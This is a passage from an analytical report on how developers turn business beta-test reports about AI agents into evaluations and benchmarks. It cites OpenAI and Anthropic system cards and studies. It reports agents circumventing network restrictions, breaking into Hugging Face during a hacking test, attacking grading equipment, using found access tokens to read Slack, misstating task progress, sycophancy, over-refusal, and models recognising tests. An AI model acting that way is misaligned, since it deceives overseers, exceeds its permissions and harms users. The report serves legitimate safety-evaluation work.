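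Some of the failures involved the kind of tasks people do in an office. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't specify whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all the data. The judge could recognise the error only because the user came back to complain. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it couldn't do.

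Sheahan gives no underlying rate, so a violation that is "twice as likely" could still be unlikely. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, only 4% of those with a worsening mood would. Mood is therefore useful mainly for deciding which sessions to read first. OpenAI tested its judges on a collection with a higher share of problem cases than real traffic, so their scores don't show how many of their flags would be correct in ordinary use.

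The method is probably weaker for business agents. Employees may be less open about their feelings with a work tool than people are with ChatGPT at home, and an agent that processes invoices overnight has no user whose mood could change. In a business trial, it may be better to look for actions, such as a handler rejecting three drafts in a row or reversing a change the agent made.

### Turning a report into a safety finding

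The developer's staff first try to reproduce the failure, using the same checkpoint, instructions, permissions and safeguards. They should not reject a report just because the failure does not recur, since a complete log can prove that an agent sent an email even if it never does so again. It helps to label each report as reproduced, confirmed by records but not reproduced, or unconfirmed. Staff should keep tracking serious unconfirmed reports. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them.

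Next, staff remove duplicates. If a handler and her manager both report the same email, that is one incident. If agents at two insurers each send an unapproved email for the same reason, the developer has one finding with two incidents. It should count both because they show that the problem is not specific to one firm.

Staff also have to separate the model's faults from faults in the testing firm's software, so they need a record of what the software sent to the model, what the model returned, and what the software did next. If the model returned a command to send the email without waiting, the fault lies at least partly with the model. If it returned only a draft and the software sent it, the firm has to fix its software. When the record is unclear, staff can change one part at a time, first giving the same input to an older model and then running the new model's saved reply through the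 software again.

Sometimes the model and the customer's permissions are both at fault. The insurer could have blocked the model from sending mail until a handler clicked "approve", and the model should have waited for approval even without that block. The report should list both causes, because another customer may have the same weak permissions, and a stricter setting at one insurer won't improve the model.

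Reports should grade severity separately from frequency, or a common nuisance may get more attention than a rare injury. On the scale suggested for the contract, the unapproved email belongs with failures that cost money, and the milk-based feed belongs with those that could injure somebody, even though the pharmacist stopped it. The tester and the developer should each grade every case on their own before comparing answers, because a tester may exaggerate the severity to get a quick reply, and a developer close to launch may be tempted to understate it.

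An AI model can suggest a grade, but a person should still decide serious cases. OpenAI's judges rated problems from 0 to 7, and Sheahan found that more capable models gave ratings closer to those of human experts.

The developer should answer every report from a testing firm, even if the report turns out to be wrong. The answer should cover whether staff reproduced the failure, how serious they think it is, and when the firm can try a corrected version. If the fault was in the firm's own software, the firm will be glad to know. A firm that hears nothing for three weeks will probably stop sending reports.

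If a disclosure period starts on the date of the report, both sides also need proof of that date. Anthropic provides such proof for software flaws by publishing a hash of each flaw's details, a code that anyone can compute from the text but nobody can feasibly reverse. When Anthropic later publishes the details, readers can check that they match the hash. A tester could do the same with a report, adding a long random string before hashing it so that nobody can work out a short text by trying likely versions.

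### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much checking a large number of suspected software flaws requires. The figures come from its own scan, which was separate from the work of its Glasswing partners.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reports that 1,587 (90.6%) were valid and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. The model had overrated the severity of the other 493 valid flaws, nearly a third of all the valid ones.

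Staff checked each candidate bug by reproducing it, grading it again and looking for an existing fix. They then wrote a detailed report for the software's maintainers. This work was necessary because maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports.

Outside firms checked candidates far more slowly than the model reported them, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". According to The Decoder, the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities by that date, leaving about 21,000 without an outside review. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and found 94.2% of those valid, leaving almost 32,000 to review. The comparison is rough because the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, but the backlog appears to have grown by half even though the reviewers more than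 tripled their total.

The scan had this bottleneck even though about nine in ten of the reviewed candidates were valid. In a business trial, perhaps one in twelve of a monitor's flags will be valid, and an agent's failure is often harder to reproduce than a flaw in ordinary code. But a trial with a dozen firms might produce only 20 reports a week. If each takes four hours to check, the developer needs two full-time people, and it should find them before the trial begins.

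Anthropic counts a reported flaw as valid if it is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. A developer that announces 40 valid reports from a business trial should therefore say whether they describe 40 different problems.

### How Anthropic's system cards report pilot use

The table compares what three of Anthropic's cards include on internal pilots, in which the company's own staff use the model, and external pilots. The imbalance noted for Opus 4.6 also appears in the other two cards.

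| System card | Internal pilot | External pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Hundreds of observations; monitor on about 10% of Claude Code actions | Mentioned in passing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hundreds of observations; monitor on about 10% of Claude Code actions | Two sentences on a few customers; separate analysis of website and app conversations |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Main themes of informal reports; automated monitoring | Main themes of informal reports |

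Anthropic writes that, on most of the points studied, Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in external pilot use didn't differ significantly from its behaviour in tests. The company uses this to argue that the tests were reliable, but gives no details of the pilot.

The Sonnet 5 card gives more detail about external users, who largely agreed with staff that the model refused too many requests and had a cooler tone. They also reported occasional invented facts and "overeager workarounds" when somebody had intentionally withheld a tool or resource. Such workarounds could be a safety finding, but the card doesn't say how often they happened, what the model did or whether the users were businesses. Anthropic adds that some of the feedback didn't match its measurements but doesn't say which, so readers can't tell whether the users or the measurements were wrong.

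The monitoring covered only internal use. It found that in rare cases Sonnet 5 tried, sometimes successfully, to get past a network restriction that blocked certain websites during evaluations. Anthropic warns that its staff had used the model too little outside evaluations for the monitoring to be as informative as usual. This warning would be even more helpful with an estimate of the number of sessions.

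The Opus 4.6 card has the most ambitious analysis of external use. It compares Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in two ways, using rated or flagged conversations from the website and app. In new conversations from the week of January 26, Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of a task it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic also took conversations in which two older models had gone wrong and had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each answer them again five times. In these new answers, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its progress less often.

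Both results could be right. Rerunning old failures shows whether a new model repeats another model's mistakes, but the new model may make different mistakes elsewhere. Anthropic also notes that it often couldn't score a rerun if the model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the original had. A developer that checks a new checkpoint only against failures testers have already reported could therefore miss new ones.

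### When testers are uneasy and the figures look good

Reports are hardest to check when an experienced person feels that something is wrong but can't say what. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

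The update did well in OpenAI's evaluations before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it launched the update. It completed the rollout on April 25, began withdrawing the update three days later, and has since called the launch "the wrong call".

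These testers were OpenAI's own experienced model designers, not business customers, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an uneasy customer. The company would probably give even less weight to a vague complaint from an outside firm, though.

The favourable figures also had a weakness. People tend to like agreeable answers, so a model can get more thumbs up for flattery, the very fault that testers are worried about. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which OpenAI believes probably made the problem worse. Business testers' satisfaction scores could be misleading in the same way if the agent praises every plan a manager shows it.

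OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some models in an additional early test phase. To act on a tester's vague impression, staff have to turn it into a question they can check. They could ask the uneasy tester for five conversations that felt wrong and five that felt right, show them in random order to colleagues who don't know which is which, and ask them how the conversations differ. If several colleagues independently notice that the model agrees with everything the user says, staff know what to measure before the launch.

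## Turning findings into the developer's own evaluations

A checked report shows that a model failed at least once. To find out whether the next version still has the fault, the developer needs a test it can run repeatedly. The hospital supplier's report is a useful example because the developer can hardly use the original record. An AI agent had confused infant twins and ordered a milk-based feed for the one with a severe milk allergy. Suppose the supplier rebuilt the case with invented twins, saw the failure recur and sent the rebuilt case to the developer. The figures in this example are also invented.

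### From one wrong order to a set of tests

The developer's staff first look for the cause, because a test that covers only twins and feeds may miss the same fault in other work. They run the rebuilt case 300 times, and the agent orders the wrong feed in 15 runs, or 5%. Then they change one detail at a time. The agent still fails in 16 of 300 runs when the twins have different addresses, but never when they have different birth dates. The session records show that it searches for patients by surname and birth date, gets two results, and sometimes uses the top one without reading the given name. The underlying fault is that the agent acts on an ambiguous search result, and it might do the same with two branches of a clinic or two invoices for the same amount.

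Detecting a small difference in failure rates can take hundreds of runs. Staff need about 280 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 5% from one of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level.

The rebuilt case still contains the supplier's instructions to the agent and its product list, so the staff replace those as well. They write a fictitious supplier with its own catalogue, a small patient database and an ordering system that triggers no real deliveries. They keep the essential detail of two records with the same surname and birth date, only one of which lists an allergy. Then they check that the agent still fails in about 5% of runs. If it no longer fails, they have removed something that contributed to the failure, perhaps the length of the supplier's instructions.

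Removing identifying details from conversations can also make an evaluation record failures that never happened. In its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI measured more made-up facts than with the previous model, but it believes de-identification may have caused false positives. For instance, a grader might see a date in the model's reply, find only a blank where the user had typed it, and conclude that the model had invented it. Replacing the removed details with realistic invented ones avoids this problem.

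Next, the staff write about 40 variants. Some replace the twins with unrelated patients who share a surname and a birthday, or with two clinic branches. Others reverse the order of the records or mention the allergy only in a doctor's note. In every variant, the agent should pick the right record or ask a person. The staff also add 40 ordinary orders with a single matching record, where asking a person would waste their time.

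Anthropic automates some of this work. In its tests of Claude Sonnet 5, an investigator model simulated situations and tried different ways of continuing them. Some simulations began with real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. An investigator model can try far more continuations than a person has time to write. But after Anthropic switched to a different investigator model, it could no longer compare the results with those for Claude Mythos 5. A developer that wants to track one fault across versions should therefore also keep a fixed set of cases.

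### Checking the grader

For most of the variants, a few lines of code can compare the order with the patient's allergies. Code can't easily judge whether the agent's statement "I checked both records" is true, so the staff use another model to grade that. They have to test this grader by having people label a sample of sessions and comparing those labels with the grader's.

OpenAI used real sessions to test the grader that looks for misbehaviour in its employees' coding sessions. Staff labelled 21 sessions as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the grader scored each one ten times. It gave a score of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, but only 69% of the time on 63 borderline sessions. The 97.6% is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 21 different sessions.

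OpenAI also tested whether the grader could detect a kind of misbehaviour missing from its instructions. Staff removed one category at a time and ran the grader again. It still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at severity 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at severity 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or above, so they could miss the others. This is a serious weakness for business findings, which are often valuable because nobody had thought of them before.

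Staff should also read the failures before they trust a bad score. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers in 86.8% of cases, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

### Holding cases back and running them again

If the developer trains the model on all 40 variants, a perfect score may mean only that the model has learned those variants. The staff therefore keep some out of training. These should be whole groups, such as every case about clinic branches, because a model trained on 39 pairs of patients will probably handle the fortieth.

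| Version | Wrong choice, cases used in training | Wrong choice, cases held back | Needless questions on ordinary orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint that the supplier tested | 5.0% | 4.8% | 1% |
| Next checkpoint | 0.2% | 4.1% | 1% |
| Release candidate | 0.3% | 0.6% | 9% |

In this invented record, the next checkpoint has learned the training cases and almost nothing else. The release candidate has learned to check for a second record, but it now interrupts staff over one in eleven ordinary orders, and a busy pharmacist may start approving everything without reading it. Both versions would look successful without the last two columns.

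OpenAI built a test from a much larger incident in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation, as METR reported the following month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff then took the hardest problems from the same benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, made a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI had penalised cheating in Astra's training but had not built training exercises to match this test, so the result is some evidence that the training also works in new situations. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect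 every other limit.

A new version may also avoid the reported error but make a different one. OpenAI tests for this with conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures how often the new model repeats that error and, separately, how often it makes any error. The result also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply.

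### Hard cases and representative samples

The variants about the twins are hard cases. Few orders involve two matching records, so a 5% failure rate on these variants doesn't mean that one order in 20 will be wrong. To estimate how often customers will encounter a fault, the developer needs a representative sample of ordinary use.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with two kinds of prompt. It built its "challenging prompts" around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. For its "representative prompts", it took typical recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply. On the challenging prompts about harassment, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were unacceptable. On the representative prompts, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break the harassment policy even without its other safeguards, a rate about 300 times lower.

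Hard cases test whether a new model can handle situations that defeated older ones. They can also overstate its improvement, because the developer chose them for the older models' failures. OpenAI makes this point about a set of attacks that other AI models had generated to fool earlier GPT models. Astra did much better on that set, though a model that was different but no better overall would probably have improved on it too. OpenAI has a method called LASER for finding hard cases in millions of conversations. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data.

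A business tester can help connect the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the supplier's records show that one order in 2,000 involves two matching patients. If the agent fails on 5% of those orders, it will get about one order in 40,000 wrong for this reason. A random sample of 10,000 orders would probably contain no such error, but the supplier can count matching patients without showing the developer any records.

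### How Deployment Simulation works

A new model has no ordinary use to sample before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a workaround called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list of misbehaviours. They then settle on a grader for each item on the list. The share of replies that a grader flags is their forecast of how often the model will show that misbehaviour after release. After release, they run the same graders on the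 model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The trial used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. The list's 20 categories included forbidden content, such as hate and extremism, and conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task or asking for needless confirmation, the habit the hypothetical release candidate had picked up.

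The simulation covers only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But an agent may keep acting on its own mistake for an hour, while a user in a chat can correct a bad reply before it does harm.

### How good the forecasts were

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurred in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 6.7. The simulation also correctly predicted whether failures would become more or less common in 12 (92%) of the 13 cases of forbidden content in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while OpenAI's challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

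The simulation's advantage over the hard prompts is smaller than the percentages suggest. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they could not predict a change in either direction. The percentages also leave out small changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change by 1.5 times or more. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

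The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet calculator hacking was also the audit's main success. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards showed that the audit would have caught it before that model's release.

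The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. In the top three rows, the forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was. In the bottom three, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecast.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
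| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would, on average, beat the assumption that no rate would change, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast with the loss −[q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)], where f is the forecast and q is the share of real replies that the grader flagged. The loss is smallest when f equals q, and a miss in a common category adds more loss than a similar miss in a rare one. Forecasting made-up facts 2.5 times too low therefore raised the simulation's loss, relative to that of the old rates, more than its much larger miss on calculator hacking did. The simulation had a lower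 loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

The simulation's median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5, roughly the same as the error from simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Most rates changed little between the two models. The simulation was closer than the repeated rates in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. A developer could use the simulation to flag large changes, and check any surprising forecast before acting on it.

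The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found that GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured the simulation. They also corrected the estimates from the hard prompts. The simulation still beat those estimates overall, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

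To find out where the errors came from, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves customers, and have since fixed the difference.

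Even a perfect simulation would miss very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

### The business use that the study left out

The main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), API traffic, temporary chats, conversations from OpenAI's own employees and any conversation with an attached file. A firm's agent normally reaches the model through the API, so neither the insurer's emails nor the supplier's orders could have been in the sample. Some of the remaining conversations surely came from people at work, but they had to paste in whatever they wanted the model to see.

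The forecasts therefore reveal little about agents in business, and reweighting cannot supply a rate for a group that took no part. A business trial could fill part of this gap. Its sessions contain a real company's instructions and muddled records, along with its software's replies, which a simulation of an agent has to imitate. The company also knows how things turned out. A grader that reads the session with the twins sees an orderly search and a confirmed delivery. If the agent never opened the second record, nothing in the session mentions an allergy, so only the hospital can tell the developer that the order was dangerous.

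However, a trial cannot provide as much data. In 50,000 sessions with one reply each, a failure that affects 10 in 100,000 replies would occur about five times, and that number is less reliable because sessions are clustered within firms. Trial data are better suited to measuring common failures and finding hard cases.

The developer will also struggle to get the data. Business customers usually have to agree to this kind of use, and when a customer has zero data retention, the developer has no conversation to build a test from. Even a saved conversation may not be enough. To replay the twins' order faithfully, the developer would need the patient database as it was that morning, and the hospital has changed it many times since.

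### Replaying an agent's work with simulated tools

OpenAI addressed the problem of changing databases and files in a separate test on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex. An agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a network request. An untested model making these calls on live systems could have done the damage the researchers were trying to predict, so they had another model simulate the tools by making up plausible responses.

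They gave this tool simulator four aids: the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

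Before GPT-5.5's release, the replays showed OpenAI that the model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were mild.

In September, OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's sessions as severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages, much as Opus 4.6 had used tokens it found at Anthropic. The simulation was somewhat less convincing this time. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of cases, though part of the drop may be due to the new judge being better at telling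 them apart.

OpenAI could build these replays because it owned the code and employed the users. With customers, it may be easier to let the customer run the simulation. The supplier could save the relevant records with each order from the start of the trial, then select 5,000 past orders to replay. The developer would provide the new model, the tool simulator and the graders. The supplier would read the flagged sessions and send back only the counts and a few rebuilt cases. The orders would still pass through the developer's servers, but under the same terms as the supplier's daily work. If the old model had failed on 1% of the orders, or about 50, and the new model failed on 100, the difference would be clear.

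### Whether models recognise tests built from real use

Tests built from real sessions may also have the advantage that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2 complete sessions and asking whether each was real use or an evaluation. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called `solution.py`. A patient named "Test Twin A" would probably also lead the model to class a session as an evaluation.

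In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A developer that wants convincing material from a business trial should therefore skip the first few days, when users are likely to be trying out the model.

The advantage was smaller with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated coding sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because several models had produced the original sessions, OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% a better measure of realism. When OpenAI excluded sessions in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Astra voiced such suspicions far more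 often in tests that Apollo Research designed for it, in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

Anthropic got mixed results for Claude Sonnet 5 when it compared its tests with real Claude Code sessions. It used probes, which detect patterns of activity inside the model associated with being tested, and it asked the model at the end of each session how likely the session was to be artificial. Both measures easily identified fully invented scenarios with simulated tools. The probes could not distinguish real sessions from tests built from them. The model's ratings could, but they failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment.

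Anthropic traces this disagreement to the real sessions it used for comparison. It compared the tests built from real sessions with the originals, in which other models had written the replies, and the invented scenarios with ordinary internal sessions. The originals scored as more test-like than the internal sessions on the probes, which made them hard to distinguish from actual tests, but tended to score as less test-like on the ratings. Part of the result therefore depends on who wrote the replies rather than on how realistic the tests were.

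Other evaluators have tried to remove this kind of confusion. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, collects new test sessions from every model it covers, because one model's logs don't show how another behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's Claude Code sessions as examples of real use, which let it separate a model's suspicion about the task from its suspicion about the software around it. The supplier's developer could do something similar by putting an invented order into a copy of the real ordering system and, with the hospital's permission, a real order into the fictitious one. If the model becomes suspicious only in the fictitious system, the staff know to improve that system and can leave the twins as they are.

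Anthropic still concludes that building tests from real sessions makes them more realistic. It adds that some high-stakes situations may have no real session to start from, and for those the developer has to invent the whole scenario and accept that the model may identify it as a test.

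## Sharing findings with benchmark builders

The developer can use its fictitious feed supplier to check whether its next model still confuses patients who share a surname and birth date. A hospital choosing between models from three developers needs the same test run on all of them, and it has little reason to trust a test that one of the three designed. An outside benchmark builder could provide a fairer comparison, but would need material from the business trial that few outsiders see.

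### What a builder needs

A benchmark builder needs to know the situation in which the model failed, including the agent's instructions, tools and records. Without these, the builder might write a question about milk allergies, which most recent models would answer correctly. The description of the failure should also apply to more than one firm, so "acts on an ambiguous search result" is more useful than "ordered the wrong feed". The builder also needs to know how often the failure occurred and in how many sessions it could have occurred.

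Finally, the builder needs verdicts from people who know the work, and they may disagree. Suppose two pharmacists each call ten of an agent's 100 orders dangerous, but only four orders are on both lists. They agree on 88 orders, mostly because the majority are plainly safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is weak. The tester should therefore send each expert's verdict and reasons, because a single agreed label would hide the disagreement.

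Existing safety benchmarks could use findings from business beta tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for predefined, known risks and 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and just 14 of those justify their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of a benchmark's prompts about violence and extremism (80.6%) and sexual content (84.8%), but sexual requests were much more common than violent ones in a public collection of chats (5.93% versus 0.79%). By the formula, the model would comply with a violent request in about 0.15% of all queries and with a sexual one in about 0.9%. The paper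 prints 1.15% and 0.12%, which don't follow from its figures and reverse the order.

The formula works only if real requests are about as hard to handle as the benchmark's prompts. In OpenAI's harassment tests of GPT-5.5, hard prompts produced far more failures than typical conversations. A business tester can help by counting cases of a narrower situation, as the feed supplier did with orders that matched two patients.

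### Five benchmark developers on missing feedback

Benchmark builders often don't learn whether anyone uses their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks on topics including mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. The researchers found them through professional networks and social media, spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026, and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

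One participant had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected models to learn the prompts once he published them.

The industry participants relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks, for their own companies' safety evaluations. One participant thought companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations, and another feared the scores give developers a false sense of safety. The participant who worked on mental health organised repeated training sessions and rounds of grading because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful.

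A sample of five people, found mostly through the researchers' own contacts, is not enough to establish how common these problems are. But the lack of feedback would be easy to fix. A business tester that runs a public benchmark during a trial could afterwards tell the benchmark's builder which tasks looked unlike real work and which failures the benchmark missed. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST, the US standards institute, could collect this feedback.

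### Benchmarks that testers own

Some testers avoid the problem of sharing by building the benchmark themselves. Harvey, for example, built BigLaw Bench and ran it during early access to Opus 4.6. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes the public benchmark, which measures the quality of legal work, as a version of the firm's internal dataset. According to Anthropic's customer page on Harvey, graders look at substance, such as accuracy and made-up facts, and at form, such as tone and length.

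Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, with perfect marks on 40% of the tasks. This is weak evidence about safety, because an agent could draft an excellent contract and then email it to the wrong client. The benchmark is also becoming too easy for the best models, which makes them hard to tell apart. Harvey reports that scores rose from about 60% for models such as GPT-4o to about 90% for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

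Harvey has since introduced a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, on which Opus 4.6 scored only 4.2%, according to Blockchain News (2026). Much of the drop may come from the scoring, because a model passes a task only if it meets every grading criterion. The benchmark has over 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 62 per task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 4% of the tasks (0.95^62). A law firm that saw only the 90.2% or only the 4.2% could badly misjudge the model.

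XBOW, a security company whose software carries out simulated attacks, has its own web application benchmark, which measures capability, specifically whether a model can help XBOW find flaws. In May 2026, Anthropic cited XBOW's praise of Claude Mythos Preview as a "significant step up over all existing models" and called the company "independent". XBOW (2026) also reported weaknesses that Anthropic's summary left out. The model was less powerful at confirming that an attack worked, could be too literal, and tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. These remarks would be more useful than the praise to a security team deciding how many people it needs to check the model's reports.

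An owner can use confidential material that it could never give to an outside builder. But it also decides which results to publish, and outsiders can check only what it releases.

### Benchmarks that a developer supports

Anthropic supported two benchmarks by academic researchers, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and uses programs to verify each one. Mythos Preview completed the final step for 18 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models completed it under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own coding tool.

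*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. An agent had two hours to break in and retrieve a secret code, and another AI agent then checked that it had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times. The researchers switched safeguards off in their main experiments and warn that a higher score means stronger attacking ability or greater risk, not necessarily a safer model.

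Anthropic gave these builders access to the model. Both teams built their tasks from flaws already on record elsewhere rather than from the Glasswing partners' findings, most details of which were still secret. The benchmarks therefore show how strong the model is, but not what went wrong when a bank or software company used it.

Even a capability benchmark can produce safety findings if someone reads the logs. When Lee and Brumley checked 615 runs, they found 19 serious cases in which agents tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges, and two in which agents tried to write outside the permitted folder. The test environment blocked all these attempts. The agents were under instructions to build an attack and not give up, so these counts are a poor guide to how agents would behave in an office.

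### Benchmarks and tests run by neutral bodies

A neutral body can bring together firms that have real applications and specialists who know how to test them. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority did this in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The organisations contributed working applications and staff who could explain the consequences of a bad answer.

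The pilot's report and case studies, published that May, mainly covered what the pairs had tested and how. One lesson was that firms should not expect existing test data to suit their application. The tests covered both safety and quality in finished applications, so a failure might come from a firm's documents or software rather than the model. The publications are useful for designing tests, but they do not give an outside builder a set of failures to run on other models.

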